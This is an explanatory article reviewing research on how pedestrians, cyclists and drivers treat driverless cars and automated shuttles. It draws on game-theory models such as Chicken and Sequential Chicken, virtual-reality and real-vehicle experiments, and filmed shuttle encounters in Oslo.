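# How cyclists, pedestrians and drivers behave towards driverless cars

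## What changes on the street when a car has no driver

An automated vehicle uses software to drive itself, with or without a person aboard to supervise. A driverless car is an automated vehicle with nobody at the controls, and a robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Robotaxis now share city streets with people who walk, cycle and drive, and those people do not always treat them as they treat other cars. Some hang back, while others go first because they expect the car to brake. A few stand in front of one for fun or smash its windows. Writers on the subject often call all of the bad behaviour "bullying", but the word is too broad, because it groups commuters who cut in to save four seconds with people who set cars on fire.

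SAE International grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Up to level 2 a person drives, and the car at most helps with steering and speed. At level 3 the software drives, but a person must take over on request. Level 4 software does all of the driving within set limits, such as one city or certain weather, and must cope even if nobody responds to a request to take over. Level 5 software would work anywhere. Robotaxis and the automated shuttles that many European towns tried out in the 2010s are both level 4. The shuttles were small, slow buses that ran on a fixed route, usually with an attendant aboard.

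Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reached 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and had roughly 4,000 cars by October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that September, according to state regulator data, and its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Baidu's Apollo Go was present in 30 cities in China and abroad by October, including test sites, and covered about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter, according to company results (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

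### How people settle who goes first

When two road users are heading for the same patch of road, one has to go first. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines an interaction as a situation in which at least two road users behave in a way that an observer can attribute to the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time. If a pedestrian waits and the driver passes without reacting, that is not an interaction, because only the pedestrian adjusted. In an interaction, road users negotiate over a gap, the distance or time between road users into which another may move. Yielding means slowing or stopping so that the other can go first.

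Traffic law sets who has priority, but how far people follow it varies. Lee, Madigan and colleagues recorded 701 encounters between a pedestrian and a vehicle at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich for *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (2020). At a Munich zebra crossing, where the pedestrian has priority, about three-quarters of the vehicles slowed and just over half stopped. At another Munich site, where people crossed without any right to, no vehicle slowed or stopped in 25 encounters. People also give up their priority or take it from someone else, and sometimes a pedestrian and a turning car both stop and neither moves. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) has a class for each of these. Local habit can also override the law. Rasouli and Tsotsos report in their survey, *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact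 with Pedestrians* (2018), that at junctions where drivers must yield to traffic from the right, they may do the opposite, depending on factors such as the street's width and lighting.

Drivers and pedestrians negotiate mostly through movement. In the three European cities, fewer than 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of drivers and about 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. Nearly nine in ten pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. When Lee and colleagues questioned some of them after they had crossed, those in Leeds and Athens reported relying much more on the vehicle's speed, distance and braking than on the driver, and about half said they had used no information from the driver at all. Drivers' steering can also show whether they will yield. In a simulator experiment by Yang and colleagues, summarised in Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special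 Issue on Road User Interactions*, drivers moved sideways away from a pedestrian when they were going to keep driving, and towards the pedestrian when they were yielding.

Eye contact is the signal people trust most. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, found that 66% of their participants try to make eye contact before crossing, and 79% thought they could see through a windscreen well enough to do so. The researchers photographed one car from six distances between 5 and 30 metres, in nine kinds of light, with the driver looking ahead, looking at the camera or absent, and asked 360 people online what they could see. At 15 metres, about 90% of answers were that the driver's gaze could not be made out, and at 25 metres about 90% were that they could not tell whether there was a driver. After viewing 12 photographs, only 53% still thought they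 could see through windscreens well enough to make eye contact.

They argue from this that people decide to cross by reading the car's motion and only afterwards credit the driver's gaze. At 20 miles an hour, a car 30 metres away arrives in 3.3 seconds, which is less time than pedestrians normally accept, so they must decide earlier, when the car is too far away for them to see the driver. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, had reached a similar conclusion from video of busy streets.

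Photographs on a screen are a difficult test, though, and the timing argument assumes a car that keeps its speed, so it doesn't apply to one that has slowed to walking pace a few metres away. Lee and colleagues caution that nearly all their sites were on 50 km/h roads, and that gestures may matter more at lower speeds, at short range or in a deadlock. *Agreeing to Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) reports nods and hand gestures in 15% of cases, often to thank the driver or wave them through. An empty driver's seat therefore probably changes little in an ordinary crossing, and most in a slow, close encounter where both parties have noticed each other and neither has moved.

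### What the software does at the same moment

The steps are similar from company to company. Waymo has described its own in the most accessible terms:

1. The car finds its position. The company maps an area before service starts, down to kerbs and crosswalks, and the software matches live sensor readings to that map.
2. It detects what is around it, using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses). Waymo (2020) put the range at up to 300 metres.
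3. It predicts. For every moving object the software computes many possible paths, with different assumptions for a cyclist than for a car. Waymo (2019) gives the case of a rider whom the software expects to leave the bike lane because a parked trailer blocks it.
4. It plans a path, a speed and a lane position that keep clear of those predicted paths, and repeats the whole cycle many times a second.
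5. If the main system fails to respond to something in the way, separate collision-avoidance systems Waymo describes as backups can slow or stop the car.

Yielding falls out of step 4. The planner keeps a safety margin, a minimum distance or time between the car and anywhere a person is likely to be. When a predicted path breaks the margin, the planner picks a slower plan, and if no slower plan restores the margin, the car stops and stays stopped until the way is clear. (The same rule holds a robotaxi in place when the person in front of it is an attacker.)

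Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 40 km/h, about 11 metres a second, towards a woman standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead, and its software puts the chance that she steps out at one in twenty. Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so a comfortable stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 21 metres, and an emergency stop, at 8, takes about 8. If the car holds its speed and she steps out when it is 10 metres away, it can avoid her only by braking as hard as possible, and it stops two metres short only if it reacts without delay. If it starts braking gently at 25 metres, it has slowed to about 20 km/h by the time it is 10 metres from her, and can then stop comfortably in under 6. The nineteen times in twenty that she stays on the kerb, this delays the passenger by two or three seconds. A company that weighs that delay against a pedestrian's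 death will have its cars slow down, and since every car in the fleet runs the same software, one bad setting would affect thousands of cars.

A human driver can wave a pedestrian across or shake his head. Waymo acknowledges in *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) that its cars lack these signals: "we can't nod, make eye contact, wave, or gesture". Markkula and colleagues sort road behaviour by what it tells others. In their terms, a driverless car keeps its movement signals, because anyone can watch it slow down, but it loses the look that tells a pedestrian "I have seen you", the wave that asks her to go, and the raised hand of thanks. Lights or text on the outside of the car, known as external displays, might replace some of this, though Lee and Domeyer, looking back on a decade of research, still find the need for them unclear.

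Driverless cars also have trouble reading human signals. The software tracks where a person is and how fast they are moving, but a small wave can mean "after you" or "stop". *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because they responded poorly to human instructions. Since these cars can't clear up a misunderstanding by gesture, they have more reason to leave room for one.

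The caution of automated vehicles shows up in recorded traffic. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) compared pairs of vehicles that passed through the same point shortly after one another. It first set a limit of five seconds between them, but raised this to ten because automated vehicles that went second at a merge often left a longer gap, which the paper attributes to conservative driving.

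Caution can cause problems too. Rasouli and Tsotsos retell the case of a 34-year-old driver who hesitated at every stop and yield sign. She had four crashes in four years and was legally at fault in none of them. In three, another vehicle, once a police car, hit her from behind. When a whole fleet is equally cautious, people can also learn what to expect from it. Waymo says cyclists benefit because all its cars behave alike, whereas a cyclist cannot know whether the next human driver will yield or cut in. Cyclists do benefit, but anyone who has seen one robotaxi give way can also count on the next one to do the same, which is why game theorists expect people to exploit such cars.

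### From caution to attack

The reactions on record run from timid to violent, and an everyday example of each shows how different they are.

A cautious pedestrian waits at the kerb until a robotaxi has stopped completely, because there is no driver to confirm that he has been noticed. A curious teenager crosses normally, then turns round to stare at the empty seat. Other people misread what the car will do. For example, a cyclist sees it stop, assumes it is yielding to her, and sets off just as it pulls away after dropping off a passenger.

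Taking advantage means going first, or cutting in, because the car is expected to yield. A driver turning left across traffic, for example, may save a few seconds by taking a gap in front of a robotaxi that he would refuse in front of a person. Provocation means trying to make the car stop or react, for amusement or in protest, without saving any time. Stumpf reports that police in Denver believe one man blocked Waymo cars with his own car and traffic cones, and threw eggs at them, around 30 times after service began there in September 2026. An attack means damaging the car, or threatening or using violence against the people inside, as when people smash a robotaxi's windows or set it alight.

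Behaviour towards driverless cars can be hard to classify. The Denver prosecutor's office doubted that egging the cars was a crime, because the eggs did no damage, while Waymo counts up to $2,000 for cleaning and the time each car spends out of service. Motive is even harder to judge from outside. Someone who steps in front of a moving robotaxi may not have noticed it, may trust it to stop, may be in a hurry or may be teasing it, and these can look identical on film.

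### What each kind of evidence can count

Few sources report both the number of times people took advantage of a driverless car and the number of encounters in which they could have. Both numbers are needed to work out how often it happens.

A fixed camera or a team of observers at a junction comes closest to a full record of encounters, because it includes the uneventful ones. The counts apply only to that junction and those hours, and many junctions see few automated vehicles. Observers also disagree about what they saw. Lee and colleagues removed "clearly made eye contact" from their checklist after pilot sessions showed that nobody could establish it with certainty.

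Recordings from the vehicles cover whole cities and millions of miles, so they could in principle give the best rates. But the companies own the recordings, and outsiders can work only with what the companies release. The choice of filter also affects the results. The 2024 intersection study would have excluded many of the encounters in which the automated vehicle hung back if it had kept its original five-second limit.

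Staged experiments test whether the missing driver changes how people behave. In a hidden-driver experiment, a person drives out of sight, sometimes disguised as a car seat, so that the car looks driverless and everything else stays the same. This isolates the effect of the missing driver, but the experimenters decide how often people meet the car, and participants may not notice that it seems to have no driver. In a Dutch experiment by Berge and colleagues, 30% of cyclists noticed that the driver was missing, rising to 98% when the experimenters prompted them. Lee and Domeyer cite a related observation by Mohammad and colleagues that studies that tell people about automated vehicles beforehand tend to find that people behave differently towards them, while studies that don't often find no difference. Experiments that prime participants are therefore better evidence of how people behave when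 they know a car is driverless than of how people behave on the street in general. They may be the better comparison for a city where robotaxis have become familiar.

Interviews and questionnaires are the only direct way to learn people's motives, but they are a poor way to count how often people do something. People misremember, present themselves in a good light and, as the windscreen photographs showed, sincerely report using cues they could not have seen. Stopping pedestrians straight after a recorded crossing, as the observers did in Leeds, Athens and Munich, reduces the memory problem but not the others.

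Crash reports record definite events and describe the vehicles and people involved in detail, but they rarely establish why anyone acted as they did. They also leave out behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as that of a driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi every morning without hitting it. Comparing crash rates with those of human drivers is also difficult, because crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

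News reports and viral clips are good evidence that a behaviour happens, but almost no evidence of how often. Reporters pick out strange cases, and people rarely film ordinary ones, such as a cyclist waiting her turn. Even a careful count can mislead. Police think one man was responsible for the 30 or so eggings in Denver, though the number alone would suggest hostility across the city.

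## The prediction that people will hold up cars that always yield

The best-known argument that people will exploit automated vehicles is about crosswalks. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to compare a pedestrian who meets a human driver with one who meets a car that is sure to stop. The paper first appeared online in 2016, when hardly anyone had met a driverless car.

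He treats a crossing without a traffic light as a game of Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first and both want to avoid a collision, but the pedestrian has much more to lose, so she usually waits, even where the law gives her priority. Most drivers would stop for her, but she can't tell which ones are drunk or looking at a phone, and a small chance of meeting one of them is enough to keep her on the kerb. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that local habit strengthens the effect, because stepping out is more dangerous where pedestrians always wait, which gives them even more reason to wait.

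Millard-Ball then replaces the driver with software. The pedestrian now knows that the car is sober, attentive and law-abiding, so she asserts her right to cross and the car yields. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he adds that the car must be able to see her early enough, and be going slowly enough, to brake in time. Within that limit, he expects pedestrians to gain by being unpredictable, because a cautious car has to slow down for anyone who might step out. He expects cyclists to ride in the middle of the lane with the same confidence. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes a line from the paper that compares the passenger's experience to a drive through streets full of unsupervised small children.

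He said in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016) that some people would insist on their legal rights and others would let the cars through, so the cars would be slower in cities but still viable. Cities might respond by giving their centres over to pedestrians and keeping cars at the edge, or by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and fining people who step into the road. Or passengers might tire of the slow rides and go back to driving themselves, since pedestrians would still wait for human drivers, who might hit them.

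### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that stepping out in front of an approaching car saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that being hit would be as bad for her as losing 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. If the chance of being hit is 1 in 100,000, her expected loss is also 10 seconds, so she gains on average only if the chance is lower.

Even a human driver who fails to stop only once in 10,000 times deters her, because stepping out loses her an average of 100 seconds and saves her only 10. If an automated car fails once in 1,000,000 times, the average loss is 1 second, so she gains 9 seconds by stepping out. She could hardly learn this difference from experience, because at ten crossings a day she would need nearly three years to make 10,000 crossings. Her choice depends on what she believes about the cars, which she may have picked up from the news, from friends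 or from seeing a few of them stop.

The result also depends on how bad she thinks a collision would be. Eleven and a half days is a low value to put on an accident that could kill her. If she thinks being hit is as bad as losing 100,000,000 seconds, a little over three years, she will step out only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10 million, and then the automated car deters her too. But people step out in front of human drivers every day, so many of them must think a collision is either less likely or less bad than these calculations assume.

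Millard-Ball also assumes that people can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive pointed out. If a pedestrian can't, and judges every car by the fleet average, then with the first set of numbers she would step out only if more than ten in every eleven cars were automated. On a street with only a few automated cars, she would wait for every car, and the automated ones would benefit from her caution about human drivers.

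The calculation so far leaves out fines, embarrassment and courtesy. These hardly matter in front of a human driver, because the danger alone is enough to deter the pedestrian. In front of the automated car, she gains only 9 seconds by crossing. If a glare from a bystander bothers her as much as losing 20 seconds, and she expects one half the time, that prospect is as bad as losing 10 seconds, which outweighs the gain. So when the danger is gone, manners and policing can decide what people do.

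### Chicken and Leader

Chicken may be the wrong game to start from. Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, compare it with a close relative called Leader, which they think fits most everyday encounters better. The lead author, Torkel Bjørnskau, works at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics and has applied game theory to traffic since the 1990s. Each player has the same four possible outcomes in both games, ranked here from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

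| What happens | Rank in Chicken | Rank in Leader |
|---|---|---|
| You go and the other yields | 4 | 4 |
| Both of you yield | 3 | 2 |
| You yield and the other goes | 2 | 3 |
| Both of you go | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the middle rows. In Chicken, backing down while the other goes is humiliating, and so worse than both stopping. In Leader, both stopping is worse, because both people are still there and have to negotiate again, whereas yielding would have delayed one of them by a few seconds.

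Leader predicts less conflict than Chicken. When two Leader players have both stopped, either gains by waving the other through, moving from rank 2 to rank 3, whereas a Chicken player who did the same would drop from 3 to 2. Leader players also welcome any signal that settles who goes first, even if it is the other person. Drivers and pedestrians who wave each other across in ordinary traffic behave like Leader players. De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, a study from the same Norwegian project, argue that people on the road simply want to avoid stopping, and that giving way is often little trouble. They use Leader to explain why drivers who approach a roundabout fast tend not to yield to cyclists. The driver has visibly committed to going first, and the cyclist stops because she can't be sure that the driver will stop, or even could. An automated car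 that brakes for everyone can't get to go first this way.

Even in Leader, though, people who know how such a car behaves can take advantage of it. Going while the other yields is the best outcome in both games, so anyone who is certain that the car will yield should go, as Bjørnskau and colleagues also point out. If the ranks are counted as points, going is the better choice in both games whenever the chance that the other goes is below one-half. The games differ in how much people mind losing, which affects how hard they compete for a gap when they are unsure what the other will do.

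People might also not care who goes first. Bjørnskau and colleagues suggest that in pedestrian streets and other shared spaces, people may only want to avoid bumping into each other or getting stuck, much as people don't mind which side of the road a country drives on as long as everyone uses the same side. Someone with these preferences gains nothing by exploiting a car. A pedestrian who changes her path slightly to let a shuttle pass may not even think of it as yielding.

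Their own interviews along two Norwegian shuttle routes, in Oslo and the small city of Kongsberg, gave the prediction limited support. They had expected people to be wary at first and to start taking advantage of the shuttles after two or three months, but thought people might later become considerate again, out of reluctance to pick on a weak road user. Most interviewees said they gave way to the shuttles throughout, and only the Oslo cyclists reported yielding significantly less over time. Between 15% and 25% were unsure whether the shuttle would stop, and experience did not make people surer. The researchers conclude that the better shuttles get at stopping, the more people may take advantage of them. De Ceunynck and colleagues analysed film of encounters on the Oslo route and also found little sign of people taking advantage of the shuttles.

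### What people do when they know the car will stop

If people will hold up automated cars only once they believe the cars always yield, an experimenter can test this by telling them so. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) told 36 people that automated cars would always yield to them and that human drivers might not, and then had them cross a virtual street. The participants, aged 25 on average, wore headsets and physically walked the 12 metres in a large meeting room in Oldenburg, Germany.

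They were playing a game in which they delivered pizza to a customer on the far side. Traffic came from the left in two waves, with a gap of about 3 seconds between them. A participant could cross in the gap, in front of the first car of the second wave, or wait until all the traffic had passed. That first car was either automated or human-driven. The automated car braked as soon as the participant stepped onto the road. The human driver stopped only if the participant made a hand gesture and pressed a button, and then only half the time.

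A delivery earned one point, and a delivery before the timer ran out earned two. In the urgent trials, nobody could beat the timer without crossing in front of a car. To make dying unpleasant, the researchers had each participant go through a virtual death in practice, and told them, falsely, that a death in the experiment would end it and cost them the bonus money. (Everyone received €10 in the end.)

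The company on the pavement also varied:

- In some trials the participant was alone.
- In some a police officer stood nearby, and half the time the officer stopped anyone who held up traffic, who then got no points.
- In some a mother and child waited for all the cars to pass.
- In some another pedestrian walked out and brought the traffic to a halt.

The average estimated chance of crossing was 26% in front of a human-driven car and 73% in front of an automated one. Being in a hurry mattered much less, raising it from 35% to 49%. One participant said he had crossed in front of automated cars without waiting for the blue light that showed they were braking. This is the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted, though participants had just been told that his main assumption was true.

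Şahin and colleagues then asked whether people were reacting to the automation itself or to the lower risk. In a second analysis, in which the human drivers would also stop when asked, the difference disappeared, with 72% of people crossing in front of human-driven cars and 71% in front of automated ones. They conclude that people would treat the two alike if the two behaved alike. I trust the direction of that result more than the near-perfect match, because the second analysis leaves out the early crossings in front of human drivers and the trials in which a driver ignored the request. The 72% therefore comes largely from people who had already got a driver to stop, and most people will cross in front of a stopped car.

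 Those figures are best read as showing that risk accounts for most of the difference.

In the first analysis, the chance of crossing fell from 38% for a participant alone to 16% with the police officer there, even though crossing was not illegal in the game and the officer acted only half the time. The officer reduced crossing by 36 percentage points in front of automated cars and by 12 in front of human-driven ones, but the study was too small to establish that the two effects differed. Based on the odds in the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant still crossed more often in front of an automated car with the officer watching (about 37% of the time) than in front of a human-driven car with nobody there (about 19%).

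Silent disapproval had much less effect. With the mother and child waiting, the chance of crossing was 39%, about the same as when the participant was alone, although most participants said afterwards that they would follow the rules in front of children on a real street. In the second analysis, the mother and child lowered the chance of crossing in front of human-driven cars by 19 points but made no difference in front of automated ones. Perhaps participants felt they were setting a bad example only when the crossing was dangerous. The pedestrian who walked out first raised the chance to 74%, but he also stopped the traffic, so anyone who followed him ran little risk.

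The game will exaggerate how readily people step in front of cars, because its scenery is cartoonish and dying costs a player only a few euros. Participants rated its realism as low. Telling participants that the cars always yield matters more for the prediction. Şahin and colleagues did this to imitate a public with years of experience, and they suspect it explains why their result differs from that of a virtual-reality study of 180 people by Kalatian and Farooq, in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when there were automated vehicles in the traffic. The 73% is therefore a forecast for a city where everybody is convinced that the cars yield, and is of little use for predicting behaviour where people are still making up their minds.

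### Cyclists who get used to faultless cars

People who learn to rely on automated cars may also come to rely on other cars in the same way. Thompson, Read and colleagues (2020) explored this in *The perils of perfect performance* with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many independent characters follow simple rules and affect one another. They simulated a city with a grid of 4,356 junctions without traffic lights, 2,000 human-driven cars and 500 cyclists, and added automated cars that always yielded and never hit anyone.

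The cyclists learned by a standard rule from the psychology of conditioning. Each time a cyclist met an automated car, her expectation of meeting more of them moved part of the way towards its maximum. If she met none for longer than her memory lasted, the expectation faded. The stronger her expectation, the less likely she was to slow down at a junction. She sometimes mistook a human-driven car for an automated one and rode out in front of a driver who might not stop. The human drivers also learned, and became more careful as they met more cyclists.

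In one experiment, researchers added 500 automated cars halfway through the run. The new cars caused no conflicts with cyclists, but conflicts between cyclists and human-driven cars rose from 54.73 to 56.13 per time step, or about 2.6%. When the researchers added 500 human-driven cars instead, conflicts rose from 54.51 to 62.94, or about 15%. Adding automated cars was therefore much safer for cyclists than adding human-driven ones, but it still made the existing cars slightly more dangerous to them.

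In the other experiment, automated cars replaced all 2,000 human-driven cars, one at a time. Until about half the human drivers had gone, conflicts fell more slowly than the number of human drivers, because cyclists were failing to yield to those who were left. After that, conflicts fell faster. Cyclists stopped less often, so they moved faster and crossed paths with the remaining drivers more, and those drivers learned to look out for them. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether this second effect would hold on real streets.

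The simulation assumes that cyclists will become careless, so it can't show that they will. Under the researchers' assumptions, the harm to other traffic would be small and would come early in the transition. They recommend making automated cars easy to tell apart from others so that cyclists don't confuse the two. Their own runs give this little support: when they varied how noticeable the automated cars were to cyclists, conflicts stayed between 55.86 and 56.21 per step.

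These cyclists also behave differently from the pedestrian in the worked example. When she couldn't tell the cars apart, she waited for every one, because a few careless drivers were enough to make stepping out not worth the risk. Thompson's cyclists don't weigh the risk this way, but form a habit around the cars they meet most often and apply it to cars it doesn't suit. If real people are more like the cyclists, the risk to them begins well before most cars are automated.

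### Sequential Chicken

Robotics researchers call the general difficulty the freezing robot problem: a robot that must avoid every possible collision makes little or no progress among people, especially once they find out that they can push in front of it. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a model called Sequential Chicken to deal with it. Ordinary Chicken has a single decision. On a real street, two people approach each other over several seconds and can change their minds on the way, so the model turns the approach into a series of small games:

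1. Divide each player's path to the crossing point into squares, and time into turns.
2. On every turn both players choose at the same moment between SLOW, which moves them one square, and FAST, which moves them two. Nobody can stop completely, swerve or wave.
3. If both players are on the crossing point or the square next to it at the same time, both pay a crash cost. The model counts everything in seconds, so this is the delay a person would accept to avoid a crash.
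4. A player who gets through pays only for the time the journey took.
5. Work backwards from the end. The value of any position is the value of the game over the four positions that can follow it, since each player has two choices.

Suppose both players are three squares from the crossing point. If both choose FAST, they land next to it at the same time, which counts as a crash. If both choose SLOW, they are two squares away, and from there every combination of moves ends in a crash. They are safe only if one chooses FAST and the other SLOW. Each would rather be the one who goes FAST, but neither knows what the other will do, so the best strategy for each is to yield with a probability of just under one-half. They then make the same choice, and crash, about half the time.

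Since this is such a bad position, sensible players try to settle the matter earlier. In the model's solution, each player has a small probability of yielding when they are far apart, and this rises towards one-half as they get closer. The chance that someone has yielded grows as they approach but never reaches certainty. The contest ends as soon as one yields and the other doesn't, and the player who is ahead goes first.

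A car that follows this strategy nearly always gives way in time, but it has a tiny chance of carrying on, which makes pedestrians hesitate. In the worked example, carrying on slightly more than once in 100,000 times is enough to remove the gain from stepping out. To avoid threatening anyone's life, later versions replace the risk of a collision with something milder, such as coming uncomfortably close, but this has to happen more often to deter people. If a close pass bothers a pedestrian as much as losing 20 seconds, the car would have to do it more than half the time to deter someone who would save 10 seconds by stepping out.

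The model also allows for players of unequal strength. When a car meets a pedestrian, the car has less to lose, so it yields less often. The pedestrian's probability of yielding stays the same, and the car therefore wins more contests.

### Pedestrians against a real vehicle in Lincoln

Earlier tests of the Sequential Chicken model used board games, people walking towards each other and virtual reality. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) was the first study to test the model on a real automated vehicle with real pedestrians. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one passenger and tracks the pedestrian with a depth camera. Every half second, the software checked whether the two were on course to reach the crossing point at about the same time. If so, it drew FAST or SLOW from the model's solution, and the vehicle drove at full or half speed accordingly.

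The vehicle's full speed was 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking pace. To keep the contest even, the researchers also slowed the pedestrians by making them place one foot on every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch that cut the motor when released. The 27 participants each made 20 crossings. Their written instructions said the vehicle would behave "like a human driver", changing speed to let them pass or to pass in front of them. If the passenger had to intervene, the participant counted as dead and that crossing as failed. Because the number of crossings was fixed, participants who wanted to go home had a reason to hurry.

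Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested, meaning that the pedestrian and the vehicle would have arrived at the same time. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%.

This is a weak measure of who dominates whom, because the experimenters adjusted the vehicle's starting point after every crossing. They moved it closer when the pedestrian had won and further away when the pedestrian had lost, to produce as many close contests as possible. This procedure pulls the result towards an even split, whatever the participants are like. The vehicle also didn't always yield, and participants knew it, so the 57% can't show how people would treat a car that does.

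The experiment is more informative about when people give way. Almost nobody had yielded four metres from the crossing point, but nearly everyone had by the time they were close to it, and the curve was close to the one Sequential Chicken predicts. The fit broke down within the last metre, where the model predicts that people yield about half the time but participants nearly always did. Soni and Fox note that few people got that close without having already yielded, and that another model might fit the data better. Any model in which people become more careful as a vehicle gets nearer would produce a similar curve, so the fit is only modest evidence for the game theory behind Sequential Chicken.

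The crash cost that fitted best was 3 seconds. Taken literally, this means a participant would have walked into the vehicle to save four seconds. The vehicle used a crash cost of 100 seconds, which the researchers had chosen from earlier studies, and they would expect people in real traffic to put the figure in the millions. They suggest that the number was low because a collision at that speed would hardly hurt and participants knew that someone was ready to cut the motor. They also note that the model counts a near miss as a crash, so the 3 seconds may mostly reflect the discomfort of being close to a moving machine.

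Tests this slow and safe can show that the software works on a physical vehicle and that people under these rules yield in roughly the pattern the model describes, but not what a pedestrian would risk in front of a car doing 40 km/h, or whether a rare threat would deter her at that speed. Researchers can't simply raise the speed, because the car must never hit a pedestrian during an experiment.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The three participants involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the person holding the switch and would not have been so aggressive without the switch. Three cases are too few to give a rate, but these participants were the most convinced that something would stop the vehicle in time, and they pushed ahead for that reason.

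## Filmed encounters with automated shuttles in Oslo, La Rochelle and Trikala

De Ceunynck and colleagues filmed whoever encountered two automated shuttles in traffic on the Oslo waterfront from 20 May 2019, when the service began, until 1 November. In Lincoln, by contrast, the researchers chose the participants, the place and the rules.

The team put up five temporary cameras along the 1.2 km route, about 6 metres above the ground. At one end, the shuttles used an ordinary street with cycle lanes, on one of the busiest cycle commuting routes into the centre. At the other, they crossed a square by the town hall, popular with tourists and closed to other motor vehicles. Their top speed was 18 km/h on the street and 7 km/h on the square. They could slow down or stop but could not steer off a programmed line, and they braked whenever something entered a safety zone around them. A steward rode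 aboard to help passengers and take over if necessary, so the vehicles counted as level 3.

Two trained coders reviewed weeks of film using a fixed list of categories. For each encounter, they recorded who was involved, what each party did and, where it applied, whether the yielding followed the traffic rules. They logged several thousand interactions, including those with cars. Each encounter was coded by only one coder, but the two discussed doubtful cases and regularly checked that their coding was consistent.

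### The shuttles' own failures to yield

The prediction that people will exploit automated vehicles assumes that the vehicles stop. The Oslo shuttles often didn't, even where the law required it:

| Who should have gone first | Shuttle failed to yield | Human driver failed to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on the crossings at a junction | 20 of 78 (26%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| Pedestrians on the crossing at the cruise terminal | 16 of 32 (50%) | 41 of 82 (50%) |
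| Cyclists going straight on beside a vehicle turning right | 23 of 61 (38%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

The figures for human drivers come from a random eight hours of film per site. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to show that shuttles and drivers were equally careful. At the cruise terminal, the shuttles' true failure rate could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower than the drivers'. The comparison for cyclists is nearly useless, because one more careless driver among the nine would have raised the drivers' rate from 22% to 33%.

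De Ceunynck and colleagues call the shuttles' record unacceptable regardless of how drivers behaved, because an automated vehicle should rarely if ever break traffic rules. That is a reasonable standard for the manufacturer. But the comparison with drivers matters more to pedestrians deciding whether to step out, and nothing they saw at these crossings would have taught them that a shuttle was more likely to stop than a car.

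The outside cameras could not show why the shuttles failed to yield. When they failed to yield to cyclists, the team suspects the cause was the familiar blind spot behind the vehicle's right side, where a cyclist may be overtaking on the inside or riding alongside at the same speed. The shuttles also yielded to cyclists more often in May than in June or October, for unknown reasons. Most of these failures were probably not very dangerous at the time. The team had planned to measure near-crashes, but the shuttles were so slow that there were too few to analyse.

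The fault can still cause harm at low speed. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, describe a crash at the Tokyo Paralympics in which a Toyota shuttle drove through a pedestrian crossing and hit a visually impaired athlete who was walking across. The shuttle's software had predicted that he would stop. The researchers compare the crash with an encounter they had filmed in Oslo.

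### How people treated the shuttles

On the two stretches of the route used mostly by pedestrians and cyclists, more than 90% of the roughly 200 pedestrians or groups filmed walking towards a shuttle moved out of its way. Many did so slowly, so the shuttle still had to slow down or stop in around 40% of these encounters. When a shuttle came up behind people, they moved aside in 45 of 53 cases. The coders thought that most of those who didn't move for a shuttle behind them hadn't heard its electric motor, and that most of those who didn't move for an oncoming one didn't realise it couldn't steer round them. If so, most weren't blocking the shuttle on purpose, though it would look much that way from inside.

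Most cyclists who came up behind a shuttle overtook it. At the three sites with enough cases for firm figures, only 21%, 5% and 6% stayed behind, and the rest usually passed on the left and usually at once. E-scooter riders did the same, but when a shuttle was standing at the cruise terminal stop, they were more likely than cyclists to pass on the right, where passengers get on and off.

Cyclists in Oslo normally ride at 15–20 km/h, so they would have overtaken any vehicle travelling at 10 km/h. They were not taking advantage of the shuttle by passing it. After overtaking, however, a cyclist who pulled back in close to the front of the shuttle entered its safety zone and made it brake abruptly, perhaps without ever noticing.

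The coders also recorded "ignorant or aggressive" behaviour, which covered stepping or riding out close in front of a shuttle, deliberately provoking an emergency stop and other abuse. They recorded it 21 times in the whole study, most often on the square by the town hall. Some pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of the shuttle, some cyclists rode straight at it and swerved late, and one e-scooter rider circled it.

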